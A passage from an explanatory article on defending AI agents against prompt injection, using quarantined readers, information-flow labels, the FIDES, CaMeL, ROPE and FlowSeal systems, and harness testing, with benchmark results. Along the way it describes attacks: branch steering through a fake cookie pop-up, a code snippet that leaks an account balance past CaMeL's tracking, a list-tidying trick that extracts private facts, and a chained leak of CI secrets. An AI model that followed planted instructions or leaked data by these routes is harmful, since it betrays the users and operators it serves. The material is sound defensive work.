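In the bug-fixing system, a quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores a disposable copy of the code. It returns a bug type chosen from a list, the numbers of suspicious files and the relevant line numbers. A planning model sees only these answers and a clean copy of the code, and writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the bug report then returns the number of the best plan. The report therefore influences which plan is chosen, but none of its text reaches the planning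 model.

The limit on an attacker's influence can be calculated. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, has a quarantined reader that returns one word from a menu of three. If the timing and failures of the call reveal nothing else, each answer gives the page at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent that acts. For *n* answers from menus of *m* options, the limit is

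influence ≤ *n* × log₂ *m* bits

The number of questions also needs a limit, because otherwise an agent could extract a sentence one letter at a time. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) allows at most five questions about each piece of hidden text and ten options in each menu. Five menu answers carry at most 17 bits, about two typed characters. This is too little for an instruction, but a single bit can still do harm if it decides whether the shop pays a refund.

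### The shop's inbox

The shop can apply this to the emails its assistant works through each morning. In the program below, `reader` is a quarantined model that may only choose from a list:

```
for email in inbox.unread():
    topic = reader.choose(email.text,
        ["where is my order", "arrived broken", "other"])
    order = orders.latest_for(email.sender)
    if order and topic == "where is my order":
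        send_staff_reply("tracking", order)
    elif order and topic == "arrived broken":
        request_refund(order)
    else:
        leave_for_employee(email)
```

The email can affect which branch runs, but it can't add a branch. A claim that a manager approved a refund doesn't affect the refund rules, because the reader can't pass it on. An email that quotes Ben's order number doesn't bring up his order, because the program searches by the sender's address. A sender can forge that address, so `send_staff_reply` uses the address stored with the order, and `request_refund` applies the caps described earlier and pays only the card that was charged.

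If Ana has placed several orders, the reader could also return a number that picks one of them. The program would check that the number is on her list of orders. Even a completely manipulated reader could then only pick the wrong one of Ana's orders.

The steps are the same every morning, so a developer can write this program once and the shop needs no privileged model for it. A privileged model is useful for requests nobody has prepared for. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to tell everyone whose lamp is delayed that it will arrive on Friday, and the model could write a program for that from the employee's words alone.

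The program handles only the kinds of request the shop anticipated. If Ana writes that her lamp arrived broken and that she has since moved house, the reader can report the broken lamp or choose "other", but it can't pass on the new address. More categories would help, though each needs its own branch and safeguards. The shop would have to sort a few weeks of old emails to find out how many fit the categories and how many would still go to an employee.

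### A furniture chatbot and a coding agent

Two of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' ten case studies show how much the right pattern depends on the job. For the furniture retailer's chatbot, the main risk is the text customers type, including prompts that someone has tricked them into pasting. The simplest design has a classifier reject any message that isn't about furniture, but an attacker can get past it by adding an unrelated request to a furniture question.

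An action selector is stricter. The system compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out one that is similar enough. An attacker may be able to manipulate the comparison, but can only trigger a request the retailer has approved. However, the chatbot will refuse reasonable requests that aren't on the list. If the retailer also wants a model to summarise the results, context minimisation can remove the customer's message first, so that a prompt she pasted in can't make the model put her data into a malicious link.

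The coding agent reads online documentation, installs packages and submits code. Asking the developer to confirm sensitive actions would slow the work and could still miss an attack. For example, a manipulated agent can write code that requires a malicious package and leave the developer to install it when the program fails to run.

The safest design in this case study has a quarantined model convert the documentation into a formal list of functions, with strict limits such as names of no more than 30 characters. The agent that writes the code sees the list but none of the explanations or examples, which makes the agent less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an injection unlikely to survive the conversion. In his post on their paper, Willison wonders whether 30 characters is safe and suggests the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which fits within the limit and refers to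 a command that deletes files. Even a short name is free text that an attacker can write, unlike a choice from a fixed list.

### What the separation costs

Jacob and colleagues tested restricted answers on three tasks. The table compares their separated agents with ordinary ones.

| Task | Model that acts | Success, ordinary agent | Success, separated agent | Attack success, ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
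| Shopping online | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Arranging a meeting by email | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

No attack succeeded against the separated agents. The researchers used one fixed injection for each task, which would be weak evidence that a filter works, but here the result follows from the agents' design.

Performance didn't drop on the first two tasks because numbers and lists could hold what the agent needed. For shopping, a quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for how relevant it was, and the agent used the median scores. For meetings, the quarantined model returned the time slots the other person had suggested. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations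 in real bug reports, which numbers and categories can't fully replace.

Nikolić and colleagues applied the idea to agents that browse the web. Their software replaces reviews, comments and other outside content with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent can still use the menus and buttons, and it can ask a quarantined model about anything hidden. On ten websites built for the test, agents completed about as many tasks as before, and the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. Around 15% of the tasks became cheaper, apparently because there was less clutter on the page.

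On GitLab, a real code-sharing platform, four of 41 kinds of task became impossible because they needed free text, such as a contributor's name. Agents regained their full success rate when the user could approve such text before the agent saw it, though this brings back approval fatigue. The method also depends on labelling the untrusted parts of a page correctly. When the researchers wrongly marked one element as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under correct labels and 17% without the defence.

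Chow and colleagues built Baya, a web agent that writes its whole program before it visits the live site. It completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An ordinary agent that could use both a browser and the sites' programming interfaces completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On a separate security benchmark, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the ordinary agents. But Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds per task, while the others averaged 87 and 60.

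Baya's higher success rate doesn't mean that separation itself makes agents more capable. The researchers first built a documented interface for each website by hand, adding rules that the sites' own documentation left out. For instance, one shop's documentation said product options were optional, but the site rejected clothes without a size and colour. Baya could also repair a program that failed, though it received only limited information about the error because a full error message could have carried text from the page back to the planning model.

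Planning ahead is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. The system in Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues' *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has to write instructions for windows and pop-ups that it can't see yet. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on a benchmark of text-based tools. Roughly half the steps were fallbacks that didn't run on a given attempt. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

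*Twin Agent* (2026) makes long tasks easier by giving up the guarantee. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to another, which does the work. In tests that included software engineering, this design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. The developer can increase security by allowing less room for hints, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks might defeat the design, so the design doesn't meet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle.

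Most customers who email the shop probably want one of a few things, so its inbox is more like the meeting task than the bug reports. The shop could therefore use restricted answers for routine emails and lose little, as long as an employee handles the rest.

### Wrong answers in the right format

Piet and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker may have. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent take actions outside the user's task. In outcome manipulation, the agent carries out the task but gets a result that suits the attacker, such as buying a copy of a watch instead of the brand the user wanted. Chow and colleagues exclude outcome manipulation from their security goal, so Baya's perfect score doesn't measure how well it resists such attacks.

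Nikolić and colleagues looked for these attacks on their own system by assuming that an attacker could choose any answer in the permitted format. Most of the attacks they found were a nuisance, such as a false report that an action had failed. But in one case, a user asked the agent to invite someone to a project called "dotfiles". The agent couldn't read the hidden project names, so it asked the quarantined model about each project in turn and acted on the first yes. If an attacker's project produced a false yes first, the agent would invite the person to that project instead. The researchers suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

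Foerster and colleagues describe a similar attack, which they call branch steering. Their system's plans usually include a step to close a cookie pop-up, because many websites show one. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie pop-up. The quarantined model then reports the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website while still following its plan. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the answer, but they also built attacks that exploit weaknesses in each check.

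At the shop, Ana can still get a refund by falsely writing that her lamp arrived broken. The quarantined model would be right to choose "arrived broken", because that is what she wrote. Reading each email in a separate call limits her effect on other decisions. If the shop counts complaints to decide whether to withdraw a lamp from sale, her email can add only one to the total, however many instructions it contains.

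## Can software track where data came from and block forbidden flows?

Dividing the work between two models prevents a stranger's email from determining the assistant's actions, but it doesn't determine where each piece of data may go. If the quarantined model summarises Ben's complaint, the harness stores the summary in a variable without recording that it may contain Ben's address, or that Ben could have shaped every word of it. Information-flow control adds that record. Software attaches labels to each piece of data, works out new labels whenever a program combines data, and checks the labels against fixed rules before a tool call runs. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of this method for ordinary programs in 1976.

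### Labels that travel with the data

An item's confidentiality label is its set of permitted readers, and its integrity label is its set of possible writers. As described earlier, combining two items keeps only the readers they share but all the writers of both. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of the two may go only to B and C:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

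If the same sets describe who could have written the documents, any of the four people could have influenced the summary.

Many systems simplify this to two labels, one marking data as public or confidential and the other marking it as trusted or untrusted. Combined data is confidential if any part of it is confidential, and untrusted if any part is untrusted.

A label can cover a whole tool result or a single field. In the shop's order records, the order number and price come from the shop's software, but the delivery note comes from the customer. If one label covered the whole record, the price would be treated as untrusted along with the note.

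Under the cautious scheme described earlier, a model's response gets the combined label of everything in its context. Costa and colleagues also mention a less cautious method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which looks for the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because it is based on fewer messages.

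### Two rules for a tool call

Costa and colleagues work at Microsoft, where they built an agent called FIDES that applies two rules to tool calls.

Under the origin rule, a consequential action may run only if the request for it came from a trusted context. The strict version also requires every argument to be trusted.

The reader rule covers calls that send information. If *S* is the set of people who may read the data and *R* is the set of people who can read the channel, the harness may send the data only if

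*R* ⊆ *S*

The channel's readers might be the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. The summary in the example has *S* = {B, C}, so the harness may email it to B but may not post it in a chat that includes D.

The table applies each rule to the shop's assistant.

| What happens | Does the origin rule stop it? | Does the reader rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email triggers a refund | Yes | No, because the payment provider may read the refund details |
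| A hostile email makes the assistant send the manager a false report | Yes | No, because the manager may read everything in it |
| A hostile email makes the assistant send Ben's record to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
| The model adds Ben's address to Ana's reply by mistake | No, if the context holds only trusted data | Yes |
| An employee has the assistant send Ben's address to a new courier | No | Yes, although the shop wants the courier to have it |

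If the software applies only the reader rule, an attacker can still control the assistant but can't make it send data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it. The origin rule alone lets data reach a new reader only when the context is trusted, and Costa and colleagues treat such a disclosure as intentional. This allows the message to the new courier, but it also allows disclosures the model makes by mistake. Applying both rules gives the strongest protection but also blocks the message to the courier.

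FIDES therefore combines the rules differently for different tools. In its tests, it allowed an email that satisfied either rule, but a payment had to satisfy the origin rule, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. A message with an untrusted link automatically failed the reader rule, because a link can carry data out.

### How one email taints everything after it

In an ordinary agent loop, these rules soon stop the assistant from doing useful work. If it opens a stranger's email at the second step, the context contains untrusted text, so every later response is untrusted. The harness then blocks a refund at the tenth step, even if it concerns a different customer. Confidential data also builds up. Once Ana's and Ben's orders are both in the context, the reader rule blocks the assistant from writing to either of them.

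FIDES avoids this by comparing the label of each field in a tool result with the current label of the context. If adding the field would make the context's label more restrictive, the harness stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible. The dual-model pattern also uses variables, but FIDES hides a value only when showing it would further restrict what the agent can do.

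For an email, the model might see the date and an authenticated sender address, with variables in place of the subject and body. It can pass the body to a tool without reading it. The body keeps its own label, so the harness can recognise when a trusted request has an untrusted argument. A rule for sending messages can then require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

Sometimes the agent needs to know what a variable contains. The model can open it, and the context then takes on the variable's label. It can instead put a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event:

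1. The harness fetches the emails and hides their text in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no.
3. The planning model opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model for the details of the event, which stay in a variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable.

The emails could have influenced only one word that the planning model reads. The event's title and time still come from whoever wrote the email, so the calendar tool needs a rule on whether to accept them.

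### How much an answer can carry

FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse an untrusted sentence.

The earlier limit for menu answers, log₂ *k* bits for a choice among *k* options, applies here too, and the limits for answers of different types add up. Three yes-or-no answers and one choice among eight options carry at most 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits. The author of an email could use them to steer the planning model in at most 2⁶ = 64 different ways. A yes-or-no answer about a confidential record likewise reveals at most one bit of it.

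FIDES's labels don't track how much information accumulates across answers. When it combines yes-or-no answers, the result still has the yes-or-no type, whether there are two answers or a hundred. A hundred answers can carry 100 bits, enough for about 14 typed characters. The harness therefore needs a separate limit on the number of questions, like the one Nikolić and colleagues set for their web agents.

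### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting and planted instructions in the data the agent would read.

Against an ordinary agent without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded. The best of the benchmark's earlier defences, which has the model discard tools it won't need, let 20 through. FIDES let 21 through when the researchers turned its rules off, because the model could open a hidden variable and carry on as usual. With the rules on, no attack succeeded against any of the agents, according to the researchers' own review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but it counts some calls that the rules blocked and some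 messages that they deliberately permit as successes. FIDES doesn't prevent attacks that change only the agent's wording, such as making it recommend a particular place to visit, and the researchers excluded these.

The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, rules off | 84% | 84% |
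| FIDES, rules off | 61% | 78% |
| Ordinary agent, rules on | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, rules on | 50% | 61% |

Under the same rules, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. With the rules off, FIDES completed 23.7 points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 6.3 points fewer with o1. This gap comes only from the difficulty of working with variables. With o1, an operator who replaced an unprotected agent with a protected one would see a larger drop, from 84% of tasks completed to 61%.

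Some of that drop is intended. In the banking and Slack settings, more than 40% of the tasks require the agent to read untrusted data before it can decide what to do. In one, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions inside, which the origin rule forbids. Other failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which tainted the context.

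A trusted context doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. It judged the transaction by the amount alone, without opening the hidden description, and changed the password. The rules allowed the change because nothing untrusted had entered the context.

The perfect security result depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which guaranteed that the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A shop has no such list of attacks to use when labeling its own data. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often an operator would get them right.

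GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so the completion rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. The tests also left out limited-type answers because the researchers found them unnecessary for most of AgentDojo's tasks.

### Leaks through the choice of actions

FIDES enforces a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if the calls an agent has made so far were run on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their confidential parts, the public parts of the results would be the same. This means those calls don't copy confidential data to a public place.

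The definition keeps *g* fixed, so it ignores the possibility that a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls. Suppose the assistant reads Ana's complaint and, only if the lamp is broken, books a courier to collect it. The booking might contain nothing confidential, but the courier firm can still infer that something was wrong with the order. The sequence and timing of an agent's calls can also reveal information, as can the size of the network traffic.

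Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would restrict the agent too much. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that everything outsiders can see, including which calls the agent makes, stay the same whatever the secrets are. To guarantee this, FIDES would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible call once the agent had read anything confidential. The shop's assistant, for example, couldn't check a carrier's website after opening an order.

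The gap matters more when a model writes whole programs, because a program can turn a secret into a choice very efficiently. Google DeepMind's CaMeL tries to track such choices. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that its tracking misses a less direct version, which works like this:

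```
flag = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    flag = False
if flag:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, `flag` becomes false and CaMeL marks it as confidential. The second condition then fails, so the program doesn't change `rich`, which stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the program sets `rich` to false and sends nothing. The outsider learns about the balance because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, and here the program reveals the balance by leaving `rich` unchanged.

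This leaks one bit per run, but an attacker may be able to repeat it. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. A secret can affect whether the rules block an attempt, so a series of attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small formal language for writing agents, to rule out such gaps. It is based on the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can't change a conversation labeled public while it is inside a branch that depends on a secret. Programs can also copy or clear a conversation, which lets developers build a quarantined model without relying on a fixed architecture.

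The researchers proved that every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent runs, satisfies a form of noninterference. They checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorems apply directly to the program that calls the model.

The guarantee has an exception, because a secret may affect whether a program finishes. The researchers also proved a limit on this. If a program fails to finish with probability *p* for one secret and *q* for another, then

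sum of differences in the probabilities of visible results ≤ *p* + *q*

For failure rates of 4% and 2%, the differences can total at most 6 percentage points. The theorem covers a program's results but not its timing.

### Newer models and deliberate exceptions

Strict tracking would make many ordinary requests impossible, so the LLMbda calculus lets a program mark a value as trusted with an `endorse` instruction. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into a category, and the program endorses the category so it can be the subject line of a reply. Endorsing a value changes only its integrity label. The LLMbda calculus paper proves that the guarantee for secrets still holds, however often a program endorses values. A reviewer can search a program for every endorsement.

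Garby and colleagues used the language to build an agent called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. A planning model writes the agent's program before it sees any outside data. It then tests the program in a simulated bank and fixes any errors there, because an error message from the real bank could contain untrusted text. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

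| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, rules off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with its rules turned on, even with newer models. The researchers cite a similar result for TypeGuard, a separate system, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its rules and 8 with them. With the rules on, Randori did much better than CaMeL, partly because it could endorse data, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's rules. There were only 16 banking tasks, and the margins of error were around 20 percentage points or more, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

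Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file whose contents an attacker had replaced. The planning model had endorsed the file because the user wanted the agent to follow it. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack, but it couldn't have made the legitimate payment either.

These results are weaker evidence for labels than the near-perfect score suggests, because planning before reading stopped most of the attacks on this benchmark and left few for the labels to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's program would never contain, so planning before reading was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, CaMeL with its rules off still resisted every attack with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5.

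### Different rules for different requests

The bill-paying attack succeeds because the agent doesn't know who wrote the file, only that the user trusts it. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the user's request to determine which sources the agent may rely on, and existing security systems to confirm where the data came from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the amount in Alice's latest email. A fixed rule that payment details must come from the user would block this, and a rule that accepts any email would let a stranger supply the account number. ROPE uses a model called a router to choose a rule for this task. The router receives the request, trusted facts about the user's account, and a table of the tool arguments that could cause harm, but never the emails.

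For each of those arguments, the router can require a value from one of three sources:

- The user's own request
- A source that the user named and that the platform can authenticate, such as Alice's verified email address
- Protected fields in the user's own records, such as a log of completed payments

It can also fix an argument to one exact value. When the agent later tries to make a payment, ordinary code checks that the full account number appears in text from an accepted source. An email that only displays Alice's name fails the check, because the mail system shows that it came from another address. Rewording the email doesn't help the attacker, since no model judges the text at this point.

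Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, another benchmark of prompt injection. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. Across four models, the success rate with ROPE was between 0.2% and 0.3%. When nobody attacked it, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of its tasks with ROPE, down from 46.7% without a defence. With three other defences that restrict an agent's tools and data, it completed between 6.7% and 18.3%. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its low completion rates reflect its own limits as well as ROPE's.

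ROPE checks where a value appeared, which doesn't prove it is the right value. At the shop, a hostile email could quote Ben's order number and get the assistant to look it up. The number would then appear in one of the shop's own records, and a rule that accepts any value from those records could let the refund through. The shop would still have to match the order to the sender, as its inbox program does. Verifying Alice's address also doesn't show that she wrote everything in her email, since she may have pasted text from someone else.

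### When someone simply asks for the data

An attacker doesn't always need a prompt injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied people who talk a personal assistant into revealing facts about somebody else. Its strongest comparison was a set of detailed instructions for checking identities and obtaining consent, which an earlier research project had developed through automated search. Under one version of these instructions, the earlier project's own attacks extracted no more than 3.0% of the sensitive items.

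Three new kinds of attack extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the items from the same agent. One presented the disclosure as a contribution to shared work, and another split the request and the disclosure between two channels. The most effective was a request to tidy up a list that mixed true and false statements. The agent wrote nothing confidential, but the entries it chose to keep showed which statements were true. Explicit secrecy doesn't rule out leaks like this one, which happen through the agent's choice of actions.

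The researchers' defence, FlowSeal, takes its labels from information such as email senders, contact lists and document permissions. Ordinary code intercepts every call that writes or shares data. It allows calls to recipients the data's owner trusts and blocks calls to those on a list of untrusted recipients. For anyone else, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so the attacker can't send it instructions directly.

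With FlowSeal, the three attacks extracted 0.5% to 2.3% of the items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences, which leaked far more under the new attacks. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack extracted 34.7% of the items under another defence and none under FlowSeal.

These results depend on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let everything through instead, one of the attacks extracted 24.9% of the items. The labels show only that a message might draw on a protected record, which is true of almost anything an agent writes after reading one. The model has to judge whether the message actually does, so FlowSeal's confidentiality theorem makes an exception for the model's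 mistakes.

FlowSeal also prevents much legitimate sharing. When the data's owner was willing to consent, the agent disclosed 32.7% of the items it was supposed to share, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

FIDES checks its rules in ordinary code, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to write that it leaves enforcement to the model and is therefore open to the same attacks. They didn't test FIDES. Whether it would stop the tidying attack depends on the rule for the tool that deletes entries. In the AgentDojo tests, the rules for deleting emails and files checked only whether the request came from a trusted source.

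### Flow rules inside the database

An operator can also enforce some of these rules in the database, so that they apply to any agent that sends a query, as Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*. The row-level access rules described earlier decide which rows a user may see, while a flow rule can also restrict how a query combines rows. For example, it can let the public see average test scores but withhold any average based on fewer than three people.

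Their policy language, FlowGuard, can also keep untrusted text away from an agent. Every table gets a column that records whether someone has checked each row. Anything that a user or agent writes starts as unchecked. For the shop's orders, the rule would look like this:

```
POLICY OVER orders
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The database drops any result row that draws on an unchecked row. It rewrites each query to apply this rule before running it, so the agent can't avoid the rule by phrasing the query differently. In an early test with one simple rule, the rewriting added almost no time to most queries, while systems that recorded the full origin of every result added at least ten times as much. The test measured speed and involved no agents or attacks.

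The rule drops whole rows, and each of the shop's orders includes a delivery note that a customer typed, so the assistant would lose the order number and price along with the note. The shop could avoid this by moving the notes to a separate table. It would also have to decide what counts as checking a note. Summers and colleagues suggest, for example, validation or a search for suspicious patterns. A pattern search misses reworded attacks, as the filters described earlier do, and the database would treat any note that got past it as safe.

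### Who assigns the labels?

All these systems rely on someone to label the data correctly at the start. A model shouldn't choose the labels by reading the data, because the author of a hostile email could claim to be trustworthy. The labels have to come from facts that the author can't change, such as who logged in, which address the mail server authenticated and who has permission to open a file.

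Even these facts can be incomplete. Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and note that someone may have since shared it more widely. In that case the label is too strict, and the harness may refuse to send the text to someone who has already seen it. An address can also belong to a mailing list with members the harness doesn't know about, so the harness might send confidential data to people who aren't permitted to read it.

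A label that is too trusting can go unnoticed, whereas one that is too strict usually gets reported because it blocks legitimate work. Suppose the shop labels its order records as trusted because they come from its own database, and forgets that customers type the delivery notes. FIDES would then show the notes to the planning model. If a note led the model to request a refund, the origin rule would approve the request every time. The wrongly trusted web page element in Nikolić and colleagues' tests was a milder case of this error.

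Systems differ in how they treat unlabelled data. The LLMbda calculus treats a value without a label as public and trusted, so a developer who forgets to label a new data source leaves it unprotected. FlowGuard marks new text as unchecked, so the same oversight would make the data unavailable. FlowSeal protects only the sensitive records that someone has registered or that software has identified from existing permissions.

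Operators can weaken correct labels later. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has passed it, though they warn against diluting the guarantees too far. An attack that fools the classifier would then be labeled trusted. Endorsement carries a similar risk if a planning model uses it freely, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their language doesn't prevent this by itself.

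The shop could manage with a few labels. Anything a customer types is untrusted, and only that customer and the staff may read it. Product guides written by staff are trusted and public. Prices and order numbers are trusted, but only the customer and the staff may read them. Labeling is much harder for a company assistant that searches thousands of shared files, because the labels depend on access settings that employees chose over many years, often without checking who else could open or edit a file.

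## How can an operator test that the separation holds?

If the shop forgets that customers type the delivery notes and labels them as trusted, the assistant may still behave correctly for months because no customer has written a hostile note. Watching it work during that time won't reveal the mistake. In a better test, the operator assumes that the model will request any tool call an attacker wants, then lists the records, systems and exits those calls can reach.

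This follows from David C's point that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the tools could. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published similarly cautious guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its main directive, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to enterprises*, tells organisations to assume, until evaluation methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

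### The support assistant under four designs

The tester starts with the tools that the running harness offers, including those of any other agent the assistant can call, and writes down the widest request each tool would accept. If the order lookup accepts any order number, the entry is "every order", even if the system prompt includes an instruction to open only the current customer's orders.

The table does this for four versions of the shop's assistant, using invented figures. The shop has 40,000 customers and £600,000 in payments that it could still refund. Where refunds are limited, the limits are the earlier ones, £40 per refund and 20 refunds a day, and nobody notices a fraud for three days.

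| | Keys in the sandbox | Broker only | Broker and limits | Limits and a quarantined reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records the model can open | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 per email | None beyond the email itself |
| Where it can send them | Anywhere | Any email address | The address on the order | Nowhere |
| Most the shop can lose in refunds | At least £600,000 | £600,000 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
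| Can the attacker take a key away? | Yes | No | No | No |

In the first design, the assistant can run commands on a machine that holds both keys. The loss could exceed £600,000 because the payment provider might accept the same key for other operations, such as changing the shop's bank details. The second design moves the keys into a broker but still lets the assistant look up any order, refund any payment and email anyone. The attacker has to work through the assistant's session, which the shop can end, but can still reach the same number of records.

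The third design makes the biggest difference. The harness starts a new context for each email, loads only the order stored under the sender's address and sends replies only to the address on that order. Someone who forges Ben's address can bring Ben's record into the context, but the reply goes to Ben. Even 40,000 forged emails would only send each customer's details to that customer.

The fourth design adds the inbox program in which a quarantined model picks a topic from a list. This stops an attacker from writing to customers in the shop's name, because staff have written every reply, but it doesn't reduce the possible refund loss, which the caps already set. If the shop worries most about refunds, lowering the cap or catching fraud sooner would help more than adding a second model. Noticing a fraud after one day instead of three would cut the maximum loss to £800.

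The shop also needs to decide what counts as a pass. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. By that rule, a design fails if the assistant, after reading Ana's email, can do anything Ana couldn't do herself. The first two designs clearly fail, and the last two fail only on small refunds, which the shop has chosen to let customers get without an employee's approval.

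### Replacing the model with a script

A written list shows what the shop intended, but the software may behave differently. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells organisations to verify that controls such as network segmentation and least privilege work. The advice is about internet-facing services in general, but it applies equally to an agent.

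The tester doesn't need a model for this, or a clever injection. A short script can take the model's place and send the harness the tool calls an attacker would want. This one checks the order lookup with two invented customers:

```
session = log_in("test_ana")

own = harness.run(session, "get_order", order_id=ANAS_ORDER)
other = harness.run(session, "get_order", order_id=BENS_ORDER)
missing = harness.run(session, "get_order", order_id=NO_SUCH_ORDER)

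assert ANAS_ADDRESS in str(own)
assert BENS_ADDRESS not in str(other)
assert other == missing
```

The first check makes sure the lookup works, since a broken function that returns nothing would pass the other two. The last check makes sure Ana can't learn which order numbers belong to other people. The shop can write similar scripts for refunds above the cap, a 21st refund in one day, and a reply to an address that isn't on the order.

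The script gives the same result each time, whereas a model might refuse to make a dangerous request one day and make it the next. If the harness blocks the call, it does so whichever model the shop uses.

### Safe decisions that add up to a leak

Testing each tool separately can miss a leak that depends on two steps of the system. Novee Security, an automated penetration testing company, found several such leaks in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2026.

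The agents ran in automated jobs on GitHub, where many software projects start a job whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a pattern common to such agents from different vendors. The model's prompt includes text that strangers can write, the job acts on the model's output, and the agent runs on a machine with access to secrets and powerful tools.

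Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Novee's Elad Meged tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. In one sequence, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and the job then published its output by default. It is reasonable to approve a command that only reads data if nobody else sees the result, and to post an agent's answer to a public discussion if it contains nothing private, but together these decisions let a stranger read secrets from Anthropic's pipeline.

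Neither step compared the people who could read the discussion with the people allowed to read the output. The reader rule from information-flow control requires that comparison. Meged likewise recommends checking again where another part of the system uses the output, because an earlier approval may no longer be valid there.

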